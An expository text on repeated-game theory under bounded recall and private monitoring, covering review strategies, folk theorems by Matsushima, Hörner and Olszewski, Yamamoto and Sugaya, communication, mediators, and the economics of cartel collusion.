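Recursive methods for public games find equilibrium payoffs regardless of how much the players must remember, so they do not show which payoffs are still possible when recall is bounded. In an example by Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota, bounding recall makes the set of equilibrium payoffs collapse for some versions of the prisoner's dilemma. But they considered only strongly symmetric equilibria, in which the players always act alike.

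Forgetting causes problems even if everyone sees all actions as they happen. Suppose two players take turns being the only one to cooperate, and they punish a deviation with a few periods of mutual defection. If they remember only the last few periods, a player can sometimes cut a punishment short by choosing actions that make those periods look like the normal alternation. Mailath and Olszewski (2008), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, solve this by reserving certain periods for announcements.

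In the prisoner's dilemma, the players follow a fixed cycle of actions that ends with a period of mutual cooperation. If anyone deviates, both defect for the rest of the cycle, including the last period. At the start of the next cycle, they look only at that last period. If both cooperated, they repeat the cycle, and otherwise they defect again. The punishment can therefore last forever, even though nobody remembers the deviation that caused it. Neither player can end it alone, because the other defects in the last period of each cycle.

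These strategies are strict, so they also work when private signals are nearly public and nearly perfect. Mailath and Morris claimed a folk theorem for this case in 2002, but they later acknowledged that the strategies in their proof did not have bounded recall. Mailath and Olszewski's strategies provide a valid proof.

Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, allow signals that are nearly public but far from perfect. Their players alternate between long phases of ordinary play and shorter phases in which they tell each other, through their actions, which continuation payoffs should come next. They can then forget how they arrived at those payoffs. For two players, the result covers payoffs above those of a strict Nash equilibrium of the stage game. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are all the payoffs above the minmax.

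The construction needs a public random draw and a signal that statistically distinguishes every combination of actions, which in the prisoner's dilemma requires at least four possible values. The length of memory grows without limit as δ approaches 1. Mailath and Morris's theorem on strict equilibria does not apply because some players must be indifferent between messages. Hörner and Olszewski therefore had to prove separately that the strategies can be adapted to private signals.

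## Folk theorems under private monitoring

Theorists can prove a folk theorem without describing every equilibrium. In a two-player game, equilibrium payoffs are always feasible and never below the minmax payoffs. To find out what very patient players can achieve, theorists therefore need only construct one equilibrium for each payoff pair that meets these conditions, using whichever strategies are easiest to check. With more players, private histories can let a player's opponents hold that player below the minmax payoff, so a folk theorem may leave out some equilibrium payoffs.

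Belief-free equilibria are easy to check, but they expose a player to punishment for each bad signal separately. With an error rate of 0.1, this limits each player's payoff to 0.875 when both are always indifferent. In the folk theorems for noisy private signals, players divide time into long blocks and judge each other on all the signals in a block. The belief-free condition, that a player's plan be optimal whatever the other has seen, then applies only at the start of each block.

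### Judging a block instead of a period

Suppose signals in the prisoner's dilemma are wrong with probability 0.1, independently of each other, and player 2 reviews player 1 over a block of 10,000 periods. Player 2 cooperates throughout and counts its good signals. If player 1 also cooperates throughout, the count will be about 9,000, with a standard deviation of 30. Player 2 sets a target of 9,100. For every good signal short of the target, it lowers player 1's continuation payoff by 1.25, measured in today's payoffs, by becoming more likely to punish in the next block.

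Cooperating for one period lowers player 1's payoff by 1 but raises the expected count by 0.8, which reduces the expected fine by 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Player 1 is therefore willing to cooperate, apart from a tiny error that arises because the count might pass the target anyway. The full proofs remove this error with small adjustments. Player 1 expects to fall short by 100, so the expected fine is 125, or 0.0125 per period. This leaves player 1 an average payoff of 0.9875, compared with 0.875 when player 2 judges each period separately.

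The improvement comes from letting good signals offset bad ones. Judging each period separately is equivalent to requiring 10,000 good signals in 10,000 periods, although one signal in ten is normally bad. Over a block that long, the number of good signals is predictable enough for the target to be just above the normal 9,000. The target cannot be lower, because a player who has already met it has no reason to keep cooperating.

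The block must also be short relative to the players' patience, or the fines would come too late to matter. One suitable length is 1/√(1 − δ) periods, which is 10,000 when δ is 0.99999999. The whole block then has a weight of about 0.0001 in the average payoff. After a normal review, player 2 needs to switch to punishment with a probability of about 1.3 in a million.

Each player thus has two plans for a block. Under the generous plan, it cooperates and fines the other player for a low count. Under the harsh plan, it defects and gives the other player a bonus for a high count. Both plans are optimal for the player at the start of every block, so it is willing to carry out the punishment. As in the two-state belief-free construction, each player controls the other's payoff, which here can be anything from 0.0125 to 0.9875.

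### Independent signals

Strategies of this kind, called review strategies, go back to Roy Radner's 1985 work. Matsushima (2004), in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, used them to prove the folk theorem for the two-player prisoner's dilemma with conditionally independent signals. The result requires no assumption about signal accuracy. With an error rate above 0.25, the two-state belief-free construction fails however patient the players are, because the expected loss from mistaken punishments exceeds the value of cooperation. Reviews still work but take longer. At an error rate of 0.4, a payoff of 0.9875 requires a block of about 427,000 periods to keep the target as many standard deviations above the normal count as before.

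Independence matters because it keeps player 1 from learning how player 2's review of it is going. Player 1's signals are evidence of what player 2 did, but given the actions, they contain no information about what player 2 saw. If player 1 has cooperated throughout, then even at the end of the block it believes there is only about a 0.04 per cent chance that the count has passed the target.

The theorem is compatible with Matsushima's earlier anti-folk theorem for independent signals because the earlier result covers only players who respond to their signals because they strictly prefer to. In this theorem, players are indifferent between the two plans at the start of each block. Matsushima also allowed signals to be correlated through an unobserved common shock, such as a change in market demand. Efficient payoffs are still possible in that case for almost all signal distributions, provided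 there are enough different signals.

Yamamoto (2012), in *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence*, extended the method to any number of players. In Yamamoto's equilibria, each player takes the same action throughout a block. The others learn that action almost perfectly during the block, so each player's plan must be optimal whatever the past history and whatever actions the others are taking in the current block. This requirement is stronger than the ordinary belief-free condition.

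Yamamoto calculated the payoffs that very patient players can reach in this way. As with belief-free equilibria, the calculation starts from the regime, which is the set of actions that are optimal for each player in a given block. A player's highest payoff is the most the others can guarantee them when they take their worst action in the regime. Their lowest payoff is their minmax payoff when the others can use only actions in the regime.

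In the prisoner's dilemma, if both actions are optimal for both players, each can get anything from 0 to 1. If player 1 always defects and player 2 is indifferent between actions, player 1's payoff bounds are 0 and 2. Player 2's "highest" payoff is −1, below the "lowest" of 0, so the players can use this regime at most half the time. At that limit, player 1 gets 3/2 and player 2 gets 0, which is a corner of the feasible and individually rational set. Belief-free equilibria with an error rate of 0.1 give only about 1.30 and 0.125. Long reviews remove this entire loss from noise when signals are independent.

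With three or more players, the others have to agree on whom to reward or punish. In some blocks they send each other messages through their actions. A player could disrupt this by changing actions during such a block, so that two others reach different conclusions about the message. Yamamoto therefore added blocks in which the players settle what the message was.

Yamamoto proved a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with any number of players, provided each player's signals can statistically distinguish all combinations of the others' actions. He also found nearly efficient equilibria for many games of secret price cutting between unequal firms. These results still hold if signals are slightly correlated, but in most games the strategies behind them reach only some of the feasible and individually rational payoffs.

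### Nearly perfect and nearly public signals

In most games other than the prisoner's dilemma, belief-free equilibria miss many feasible and individually rational payoffs, even with almost no noise. *The Folk Theorem for Games with Private Almost-Perfect Monitoring* (Hörner and Olszewski, 2006) solved this by letting players coordinate within blocks of periods. At the start of a block, each player uses its actions to tell the others whether it is being generous or harsh. The combination of messages determines what they all play for the rest of the block. If someone deviates, the others have time to hold that player to its minmax payoff before the block ends.

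The players are indifferent between the generous and harsh plans at the start, but later in the block their best actions depend on what they believe the others have seen. With nearly perfect signals, these beliefs are easy to work out, because all players almost certainly saw the same actions. The signal errors may be correlated in any way. The theorem covers every finite game in which the set of feasible and individually rational payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players, including the battle of the sexes. The players do not need to communicate directly or observe a public random draw.

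Hörner and Olszewski (2009), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem?*, used the finite-memory strategies described earlier for signals that are nearly public but may be inaccurate. In these strategies, players regularly announce continuation payoffs through their actions. More patient players must specify these payoffs more precisely, but each halving of 1 − δ adds only a fixed number of yes-or-no messages. Even if players repeat each message many times to make it reliable, communication takes up a negligible part of the game.

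With two players, the need for truthful reports limits the result. A player who is due a low continuation payoff would rather not report it, so each player needs a message that forces the other's payoff to its lowest level. If both send this message, both payoffs must be at their lowest at once. Hörner and Olszewski support such a pair of payoffs by having the players play a stage-game equilibrium, so they cover only payoffs above those of that equilibrium. With more than two players, they cover payoffs above the pure-strategy minmax.

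The theorem for nearly public signals fixes the discount factor first and then requires the signals to be close enough to public. A higher discount factor may require signals that are even closer to public. The theorem therefore does not cover the case where the signals stay slightly private while the players become ever more patient.

### How correlated signals interfere with a review

When signals are noisy and correlated, players learn during a block how their own review is going. Suppose each signal is still wrong with probability 0.1, but both are wrong together with probability 0.07. Player 1 knows that player 2 is following the generous plan, so it recognises each bad signal as an error. After a bad signal, player 1 thinks it 70 per cent likely that player 2 saw one too, compared with only about 3 per cent after a good signal.

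Player 1 should see about 990 errors in the first 9,900 periods. If it has seen fewer than 840, it expects player 2's final count to pass 9,100. Further cooperation would then probably earn it nothing, so it prefers to defect for the rest of the block. This happens in fewer than one block in a million, but in equilibrium players must behave optimally after rare histories too.

One response is to limit how much players can learn. *Efficiency in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring* assumes that a player can infer more about the other's signal from its own action than from its own signal. In the example, player 1's action changes the probability that player 2 sees a good signal by 0.8, while player 1's signal changes it by 0.67. A later version, by Fong, Gossner, Hörner and Sannikov, assumes positively correlated signals, at least one of which is strong evidence of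 defection. Under these conditions, patient players in the two-player prisoner's dilemma can each get a payoff close to 1. But Yamamoto notes that these equilibria do not reach all feasible and individually rational payoffs.

According to Sugaya's 2011 working paper *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, with arbitrary correlation no punishment rule can be nearly efficient and also make players want to cooperate after every history, so cooperation has to break down sometimes.

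If player 1 starts to defect, player 2 can infer that player 1 has seen unusual signals. Player 1 also uses those signals to review player 2, so player 2 may learn something about that review and change its behaviour. Player 1 could then learn from that change. In this chain of learning, as Sugaya calls it, each player would have to form beliefs about the other's beliefs about its own beliefs, and so on without end.

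### Rounds, messages and mixing

Sugaya's solution for the prisoner's dilemma divides each block into a fixed number of rounds of T periods each. Player 2 reviews player 1 while following the generous plan.

1. Within a round, player 1's fine changes by 1.25 for every good signal, even above the target. Learning about the count during the round therefore doesn't change player 1's incentives, and it is willing to take the same action throughout.
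2. If the count passes the target in some round, player 2 stops reviewing for the rest of the block. Player 1 then does best to defect. A fixed fine ensures that it gains nothing overall from the end of the review.
3. After each round, player 2 sends player 1 a message saying whether the review is still going on.

If the count passes the target in a round, the fine for that round becomes a bonus. Player 2 cannot give a bonus under the generous plan, because that plan already gives player 1 the highest continuation payoff available. Player 2 therefore adds a fixed fine of 1.25T to every block, enough to offset the largest possible bonus. With 100 rounds and a target one percentage point above the normal rate of good signals, the total expected fine is 1.25 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.025 per period. The payoff is then about 0.975, and more and longer rounds bring it closer to 1.

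If player 1's own signals suggest that player 2's count did not pass the target, player 1 obeys the message only with a small probability and otherwise continues to cooperate. It always obeys if its signals suggest that the count may have been unusually high. Whenever player 1 obeys, it adjusts player 2's fines so that player 2 is indifferent between all its actions for the rest of the block. Player 2 therefore has no reason to lie, and the adjustment lowers payoffs only slightly because player 1 rarely obeys.

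The messages are less reliable than the reviews. A message goes wrong with probability roughly exp(−√T), while a player's inference from a whole round is wrong with probability roughly exp(−T). Ignoring constants, these probabilities are e⁻¹⁰⁰ and e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ when T is 10,000.

This difference, together with the mixing, stops the chain of learning. Suppose player 1 tells player 2 that player 1's review has ended, but player 2 keeps cooperating. If player 2 never randomised, player 1 might conclude that player 2 had seen signals that made it ignore the message, and might then revise its opinion of its own review. With mixing, player 2 may have obeyed a garbled message. This is very unlikely, but far more likely than a mistake in player 1's inference from the last round. Player 1 therefore attributes the cooperation to a garbled message and does not change its plan.

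The same reasoning must hold for a player who obeyed a message and now suspects it was wrong. In that case, the sender has almost certainly noticed signs of an error too, and has made the receiver indifferent for the rest of the block. The receiver cannot observe whether this has happened, but has no reason to stop obeying.

Each player must also build its count so that its own actions cannot influence the other player's estimate of it. Otherwise, player 2 could try to convince player 1 that the review was still going on. A player needs several different signals to build such a count.

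The players need no separate means of communication. To send a message, a player repeats one of two actions for about √T periods, a small part of a round. The receiver infers the message from how often it sees each signal. Because the players' signals are correlated, when the receiver sees an unusual set of signals, the sender usually does too, which is how the sender notices an error.

So far the strategies are only approximately optimal. At the end of each block, the players use their actions to report what they did and saw. The other player uses each report to adjust the reporting player's continuation payoffs slightly, so that following the plan becomes exactly optimal. The other player also imposes a small penalty that grows with the squared difference between their own record and the record predicted from the report. An honest report gives the best prediction and so minimises the expected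 penalty. Reporting takes little time because a player needs to report only how often each combination of action and signal occurred in each round.

### The general theorem

The version that appeared in a journal, Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, covers two players. The 2011 working paper covers any number and states these conditions:

- The set of feasible and individually rational payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players.
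- Each player has at least twice as many possible signals as there are actions in total, adding up the numbers of actions of all players.
- The signal distribution is generic, meaning that it avoids certain exact coincidences between probabilities, which almost every distribution does.

For any payoffs in the interior of that set, there is then a threshold below 1 such that, for every δ above it, some sequential equilibrium gives the players exactly those payoffs. The players need no direct communication or public random draw.

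In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, Sugaya's theorem as stated requires eight possible signals for each player, although its proof needs only six. It therefore doesn't cover the two-signal example with correlated errors, where patient players can still get 0.875 each in a belief-free equilibrium. It also doesn't automatically include Matsushima's theorem, which assumes conditional independence, because that assumption holds only when the signal probabilities satisfy exact equalities.

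| Result | Monitoring | Games | Payoffs patient players can reach | New step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matsushima (2004) | Conditionally independent, any accuracy | Two-player prisoner's dilemma | All feasible and individually rational payoffs, approximately | Review over long blocks |
| Hörner and Olszewski (2006) | Nearly perfect, any correlation | Finite games that meet the dimension condition | All, approximately | Coordination through actions within a block |
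| Hörner and Olszewski (2009) | Nearly public | Finite games with signals that distinguish all action combinations | Two players: those above a strict stage-game equilibrium; more players: those above the pure-strategy minmax | Regular messages in place of long memory |
| Fong, Gossner, Hörner and Sannikov | Noisy and correlated, with restrictions | Two-player prisoner's dilemma | Close to 1 each | Noise and correlation together |
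| Yamamoto (2012) | Independent or nearly so | Any number of players | All in the prisoner's dilemma, usually fewer elsewhere | Reviews with coordinated rewards and punishments |
| Sugaya (2022) | Almost any, with enough signals | Two-player games; any number of players in the 2011 version | All, approximately | Mixing and noisy messages |

In *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games*, Sugaya and Yamamoto (2020) extended the folk theorem to games in which players must also learn an unknown state of the world from their private signals. For almost all signal distributions, the players can learn the state together and still cooperate.

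### What patience hides

These theorems describe the limit as δ approaches 1 and do not give the set of equilibrium payoffs at a particular δ. At δ = 0.9, a reward 100 periods away has a weight below 0.00003, so a review of 10,000 periods is useless. The public method can compute the set of perfect public equilibrium payoffs at δ = 0.9, but the folk theorems provide no such method for private strategies.

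Letting δ approach 1 while the signals stay the same can also make monitoring look better than it is in practice, because players can collect almost unlimited evidence before their discounted payoffs change much. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) let patience and monitoring precision change together. They derive an upper bound on the strength of players' incentives that depends on both, and on how much payoffs vary in equilibrium.

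The strategies are also very complex. The main text of Sugaya's 2011 paper proves the theorem only for the two-player prisoner's dilemma, and even there it assumes that the players can talk and see a public random draw. The general proof takes another 38 sections. The players must know the signal probabilities precisely and keep track of several kinds of round and message. They must also be exactly indifferent at the start of each block, so the objections to exact indifference in belief-free equilibria apply here too. The theorems show that cooperation is possible in equilibrium, but they are weak evidence that real firms or people would find these equilibria.

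### One strategy for every high discount factor

In the review example, the fine of 1.25 is measured in today's payoffs, so the switching probability that imposes it depends on the discount factor δ. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* requires one strategy profile to be an equilibrium for all sufficiently high δ, which rules out these review strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma with conditionally independent signals, only permanent defection meets this requirement if every signal can follow every action. By Matsushima's folk theorem, strategies tailored to δ can support almost any feasible and individually rational payoff under the same monitoring.

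The proof starts from the first period, if there is one, in which a player either randomises or lets its action depend on its history. Before then, everyone's actions are fixed in advance, so the private histories are independent and no player knows anything useful about the others' histories. Each player must therefore be indifferent between the actions it might take in that period. If it is indifferent at every high discount factor δ, the two plans it is choosing between must give the same expected payoff in each period, because two different streams of expected payoffs cannot have equal discounted values over a whole range of discount factors. The player must therefore be indifferent in the stage game too. But in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always yields one unit more, so no such period exists. Actions therefore never respond to signals, and both players defect.

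This conclusion does not hold in every game. The paper gives an example in which two players get 4 each if both are peaceful and 0 each if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. Each signal is correct with probability 0.9. In odd periods both players are peaceful. In even periods, a player is aggressive after an aggressive signal, and aggressive with probability 4/9 after a peaceful one. If both were peaceful in the odd period, each is then aggressive with probability 1/2, which is a stage-game equilibrium. A player who is aggressive in an odd period makes the other much more likely to be aggressive in the next period, which deters odd-period aggression for every δ above 0.8.

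This example works because the players are indifferent within the stage game itself, so their indifference doesn't depend on δ. The theorem covers only conditionally independent private signals. It is still unknown how much the requirement restricts behaviour under general private monitoring, where Sugaya's folk theorem applies.

### Large populations

Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, reached a negative result by holding δ fixed while the number of players grows. In a large group, one person's action may have little effect on what anybody sees. They measured this effect with differential privacy, a concept computer scientists developed to protect individuals' data. Signals satisfy it with parameters ε and γ if, whenever one player changes its action, the probability P(E) of any event E concerning the signals changes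 to a P′(E) that satisfies

e^(−ε)P(E) − γ ≤ P′(E) ≤ e^ε P(E) + γ.

If ε and γ are small, a deviation hardly changes the signals, so the others can hardly reward or punish it. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a deviation can change the player's expected continuation payoff by at most e^ε − 1 + γ. In equilibrium, the immediate gain from any deviation can therefore be at most

(e^ε − 1 + γ)δ/(1 − δ).

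With ε = 0.001, γ = 0 and δ = 0.9, the limit is about 0.009, so the players must be very close to a stage-game equilibrium in every period. This is an approximate Nash equilibrium under public monitoring, but an approximate correlated equilibrium under private monitoring, because players can still coordinate their actions through their private histories.

At δ = 0.9999, the same calculation gives a limit of about 10, which is no restriction. The result is therefore consistent with the folk theorems, which hold the number of players and the signals fixed as the players become more patient. The two-player prisoner's dilemma with an error rate of 0.1 is far from the large-population case. A defection raises the probability of a bad signal from 0.1 to 0.9, so with γ = 0, ε must be at least 2.2.

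In *Repeated games with many players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that when signals have independent noise for each player, cooperation is impossible if the amount of information the signals can carry about each player's action is much smaller than the discount rate. A large group can therefore cooperate only if monitoring improves or patience increases as the group grows.

### Ignoring rare histories

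Much of the complexity in Sugaya's construction comes from histories that almost never occur. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) weakens the definition of equilibrium so that players may ignore such histories, which allows much simpler strategies. Players agree on how likely each of them is to take each action, test statistically whether the observed actions fit those probabilities, and switch permanently to punishment if the evidence that someone has deviated becomes strong enough. Sufficiently patient players can approximate any feasible and individually rational payoffs this way.

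But monitoring in the paper is public. All players see everyone's realised actions, though not the probabilities behind them, and use strategies that depend only on this public record. If a player has agreed to cooperate 90 per cent of the time, for example, a single defection does not show that the player broke the agreement. Everyone applies the same test to the same data, so they all know when punishment begins and the chain of learning cannot arise.

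Capitaine and colleagues offer two kinds of test. One updates the evidence after every period and keeps the probability of ever punishing an innocent player below a chosen level. It gives only a Nash equilibrium, and only against players who deviate in the same way in every period. The other examines fixed batches of periods. It deters arbitrary deviations and satisfies a relaxed form of subgame perfection, but it does not limit the probability of a false punishment over the whole game. Under private monitoring, each player would have different data and could reach a different verdict, and with permanent punishment, players would again have to infer whether the others had started to punish too.

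## Communication and mediators

Players with private signals can create shared data by telling each other what they have seen. They can also take advice from a mediator, a device that privately recommends actions according to a rule it is committed to. Either addition changes the game and restores a recursion on payoffs.

### Announcements as a public history

Suppose that at the end of each period, after seeing their private signals, all players simultaneously announce a message. Past messages then form a public history, even though the signals remain private. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2024) defines a public strategy as one in which past messages alone determine both the player's action and the rule for turning the new signal into a message.

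If everyone uses such strategies, all players know which continuation payoffs w(m) follow the messages m. These payoffs replace w(y) in the public method, and every payoff in a bounded self-generating set is again an equilibrium payoff. The recursion covers only equilibria in these strategies. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that the version in Matsushima and Kandori's 1998 paper characterises a subset of the equilibrium payoffs that is still large enough for a folk theorem.

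With communication, the incentive constraints must rule out false reports as well as wrong actions, and combinations of the two. Communication alone does not make grim trigger an equilibrium. Suppose a report of a bad signal starts permanent defection. A player who sees a bad signal in the first period knows that it is an error and that reporting it would end cooperation. The player therefore reports a good signal, so defections go unpunished.

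### Making truthful reports optimal

As McLean and colleagues describe it, Matsushima and Kandori's solution makes each player's future payoff independent of that player's own message, so the player has no reason to lie.

In the prisoner's dilemma with independent errors of 0.1, player 2's report would affect only player 1's continuation payoff. The fine for a bad report must be as large as in the belief-free equilibrium, so false alarms again reduce each player's payoff to 0.875. The players cannot avoid this loss by transferring player 1's fine to player 2, because player 2 would then always report a bad signal.

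A third player can solve this problem. Suppose firm 3's sales react differently to a price cut by firm 1 and a price cut by firm 2. If firm 3's report suggests that firm 1 cut its price, the firms shift some future profit from firm 1 to firm 2. This deters firm 1 without reducing total profit, and firm 3 gains nothing by lying because its future profit does not depend on its report. For this to work for every pair of players, the other players' signals must reveal when one of the pair deviates and which one it was. On this basis, Matsushima and Kandori proved folk theorems in which players voluntarily report what they have observed, and concluded that theory supports the conventional wisdom that communication helps firms collude.

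### Strict reasons to tell the truth

Players who are indifferent about their reports have no strict incentive to be honest, but a scoring rule can provide one when signals are correlated. As with the final reports in Sugaya's folk theorem, each report implies a forecast of the others' reports, and the player incurs a small penalty based on the forecast's squared error.

In the earlier example with correlated errors, if both players cooperate, a player expects a bad report from the other with probability 70 per cent after a bad signal and about 3 per cent after a good one. The expected squared errors are:

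| Signal seen | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 0.21 | 0.65 |

With independent errors, the correct forecast is 10 per cent after either signal, so honest reports predict no better than false ones. No other reward scheme can help, because both signals leave a player with the same belief about the others' reports, and a message that is strictly best after one signal is therefore strictly best after the other. Players who send only messages they strictly prefer thus reveal nothing about their signals, and Matsushima's anti-folk theorem applies again.

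Matsushima and Kandori also discuss a scoring rule, but McLean and colleagues point out that the strict incentive it provides in Matsushima and Kandori's folk theorem vanishes in the limit at the minmax payoffs. McLean and colleagues instead fix a margin η in advance. After every public history, any deviation in action or report that makes a difference to anyone must leave the deviator worse off by at least η, measured in one period's payoff.

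To find the payoffs that very patient players can reach with this margin, they solve a static problem for each set of weights on the players' payoffs. They look for the highest weighted total that one period of play can support when players also receive rewards and fines that depend on the messages but cannot raise the weighted total. Each solution rules out all payoffs with a higher weighted total, and the payoffs that remain after solving for every set of weights form an upper bound at every discount factor. If this set has an interior, sufficiently patient players can reach approximately all of it.

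The folk theorem then needs two kinds of condition. The players' joint reports must reveal deviations and identify who made them, except for deviations that already lower the deviator's stage-game payoff by at least η. Each player must also lose at least η by deviating from its own action, both where it gets its highest payoff and where the others hold it to its minmax payoff. The prisoner's dilemma meets this second condition for any η up to 1, because a defector loses 1 by switching to cooperation whether the other player cooperates or defects.

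### Reporting late

Olivier Compte's 1998 paper on communication reduced the loss from false alarms in another way, by having players keep their signals to themselves for a block of T periods and then report them all at once.

In the prisoner's dilemma with independent errors, player 2 reports its count of good signals at the end of the block. The arithmetic is the same as for the reviews described earlier, so a block of 10,000 periods again raises player 1's payoff from 0.875 to 0.9875. If player 2 reported signals immediately instead, player 1 would know when the count had passed the target and would then stop cooperating.

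In Matsushima's later reviews without communication, the count stays secret. Player 2 has to carry out the punishment alone, so it must be indifferent between the generous and harsh plans. After a public report, both players know the count and can change their behaviour together, so player 2 needs to be indifferent only about what it reports.

With correlated signals, a player can again use its own signals to estimate how its review is going. Chan and Zhang (2016) explain in *Approximate efficiency in repeated games with side-payments and correlated signals* that the others cannot fix this by punishing more heavily the players who think they are unlikely to be punished, because those players would then hide what they believe. Ichiro Obara showed in 2009 that delayed reports still work if, for at least one player, the others' signals can expose any combination of a wrong action and a false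 report.

*The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya 2012) requires only that, for each player, some other player's signals can distinguish all of that player's actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two signals per player are enough, however their errors are correlated, whereas Sugaya's theorem without communication requires eight. The players divide time into long rounds and announce before each round what they will do. If a player announces the wrong action, the other adjusts its strategy to make the announced action optimal and also punishes the wrong announcement.

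When two players' messages are hard to reconcile, neither the players nor an observer can tell which of the two is more likely to have lied. In Sugaya's construction, the players then punish each other by playing a stage-game equilibrium for a long time. The theorem therefore covers payoffs above those of that equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, these are all the payoffs above the minmax payoffs.

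### Paying each other

Chan and Zhang drop the requirement that signals reveal deviations. They assume that players see their own payoffs and can pay each other at the end of each period, and that any combination of signals can follow any actions. They also assume that any deviation by one player from the efficient outcome lowers the players' total payoff.

The central idea is to make each player's reward rise and fall with what the others earn. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 but lowers the other player's payoff by 2. If the defector also loses whatever the other player loses, the defector ends up worse off. A deviation that has no effect on the others' signals needs no punishment, because it leaves their payoffs unchanged while lowering the total, so the deviator must lose.

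Each player therefore reports its earnings at the end of a block, and the others pay a penalty equal to any shortfall from a target slightly above the expected level. With correlated signals, player 1 may learn that player 2's earnings have probably passed the target, so player 1 could defect without raising its penalty. Chan and Zhang add side bets to prevent this. Whenever player 1 believes player 2's earnings are above the target, player 1 also expects a bonus equal to the excess, so it still gains when player 2 earns more. The bets are designed so that player 2 assigns the same low probability to having to pay, whatever it has seen. A scoring rule then makes honest reports strictly optimal.

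The penalties and bets reduce payoffs only slightly on average, so patient players come close to the highest total payoff. It is unknown whether they could do so in this model without communicating. The assumptions fit some cartels well, since firms see their own profits and members of real cartels have compensated each other by trading goods.

### The legal objection

A theory of collusion in which firms report their sales to each other seems to depend on communication that antitrust law exists to prevent, and firms that obey the law cannot use these strategies. But the results may help explain why other firms risk meeting to exchange figures when they could try to collude in silence. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a European Commission decision on a citric acid cartel whose typical member reported its sales to a trade association every month, with Swiss accountants auditing the figures once a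 year. The audits suggest that members did not rely on indifference between true and false reports to keep each other honest.

A ban on talking would not make collusion impossible in theory either. Sugaya designed the announcements so that players could replace them with messages sent through their actions. Doing so requires much more patience and far more complicated strategies, so a ban could still work in practice. Partners in a firm, or an employer and its workers, face no such ban.

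### Can people use correlated reports?

Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna proposed a simpler use for reports. Two firms' sales may move together when they charge similar prices and separately when one undercuts the other. If the firms report their sales, a mismatch is evidence of cheating, even if neither figure means much by itself.

Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested whether people can draw this inference. Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma that continued after each round with probability 0.8. On the payoff scale used here, a player who defected against a cooperator got 1.8, and the cooperator got −0.8. Each player's action produced a signal that was wrong with probability 0.2. Both players saw both signals, so monitoring was public and neither player had private information to report. The public signals took the place of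 truthful reports, so the experiment tested how people use such reports but not whether they would give them.

In one treatment the two signals were independent. In the other they were always identical if both players took the same action, and independent if they did not. A mismatch therefore proved that someone had defected. With correlated signals, players can cooperate until the signals differ and then defect forever. This rule is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.54, and two players who use it never punish each other by mistake. With independent signals, grim trigger is an equilibrium only if δ is at least 0.81, just above the 0.8 in the experiment.

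More than half of the subjects in the correlated treatment used strategies that depended on whether the signals matched, and most of these used the permanent trigger. But subjects in this treatment did not cooperate more than those with independent signals. Bao and colleagues explain this partly by the permanent trigger, which starts punishment at the first mismatch and never ends it, and so led to many punishments. They also point out that subjects with independent signals were very lenient, since they could never be sure that the other player had defected. The theory compares the best that players can do in each treatment, and the subjects with independent signals were not playing the worst-case strategies that would have made those signals a handicap.

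### A mediator who sees every action

Communication gives players a new way to reach certain payoffs. Sugaya and Wolitzky instead use a mediator to establish an upper bound on the payoffs players can achieve without one. They take no position on whether such a mediator is realistic.

In Sugaya and Wolitzky's comparison game, the mediator privately recommends an action to each player at the start of every period. The players then choose their actions. Everyone, including the mediator, sees these actions, but the players do not see each other's recommendations. Sugaya and Wolitzky call this mediated perfect monitoring.

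Let dᵢ be the most that player i could ever gain in one period by disobeying a recommendation, whatever the recommended actions are. Define

wᵢ = (i's minmax payoff) + ((1 − δ)/δ)dᵢ.

A player will follow any recommendation if they expect a continuation payoff of at least wᵢ after obeying and the minmax payoff forever after disobeying. The main theorem assumes that some feasible payoffs give both players more than their wᵢ. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, the minmax payoff is 0 and dᵢ is 1, so wᵢ is (1 − δ)/δ. Both players can get more than this if δ is above 1/2.

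Under this condition, no private monitoring structure in a two-player game allows equilibrium payoffs beyond the efficient frontier of the mediated game. More exactly, for any non-negative weights on the two players' payoffs, the highest weighted sum of equilibrium payoffs under private monitoring is no greater than the highest under mediated perfect monitoring.

The proof starts from an arrangement in which the mediator sees everything, but each player sees only its own action and recommendation. The mediator can imitate any private signals, so the equilibrium payoffs of this arrangement include those of every private monitoring structure. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that revealing all past actions and recommendations to the players does not lower the efficient frontier. At an efficient pair of payoffs, at most one player can be below its wᵢ. The other player's payoff is high enough that it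 will obey the mediator whatever it learns. The mediator can therefore base future recommendations only on what the worse-off player already knew, so the extra information does not help that player find a profitable deviation.

### A recursion with hidden punishments

Sugaya and Wolitzky compute the mediated payoffs with a modified version of the operator B. For a set W of possible continuation payoffs, the new operator collects the payoffs that players can get today if obedience leads to continuation payoffs in W and a deviator gets only the minmax payoff from then on. If the mediator draws recommendations a at random and γ(a) is the continuation payoff after everyone obeys, then for every recommendation aᵢ that player i might receive and every other action a′ᵢ,

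E[(1 − δ)uᵢ(a) + δγᵢ(a) | aᵢ] ≥ E[(1 − δ)uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) | aᵢ] + δ(i's minmax payoff).

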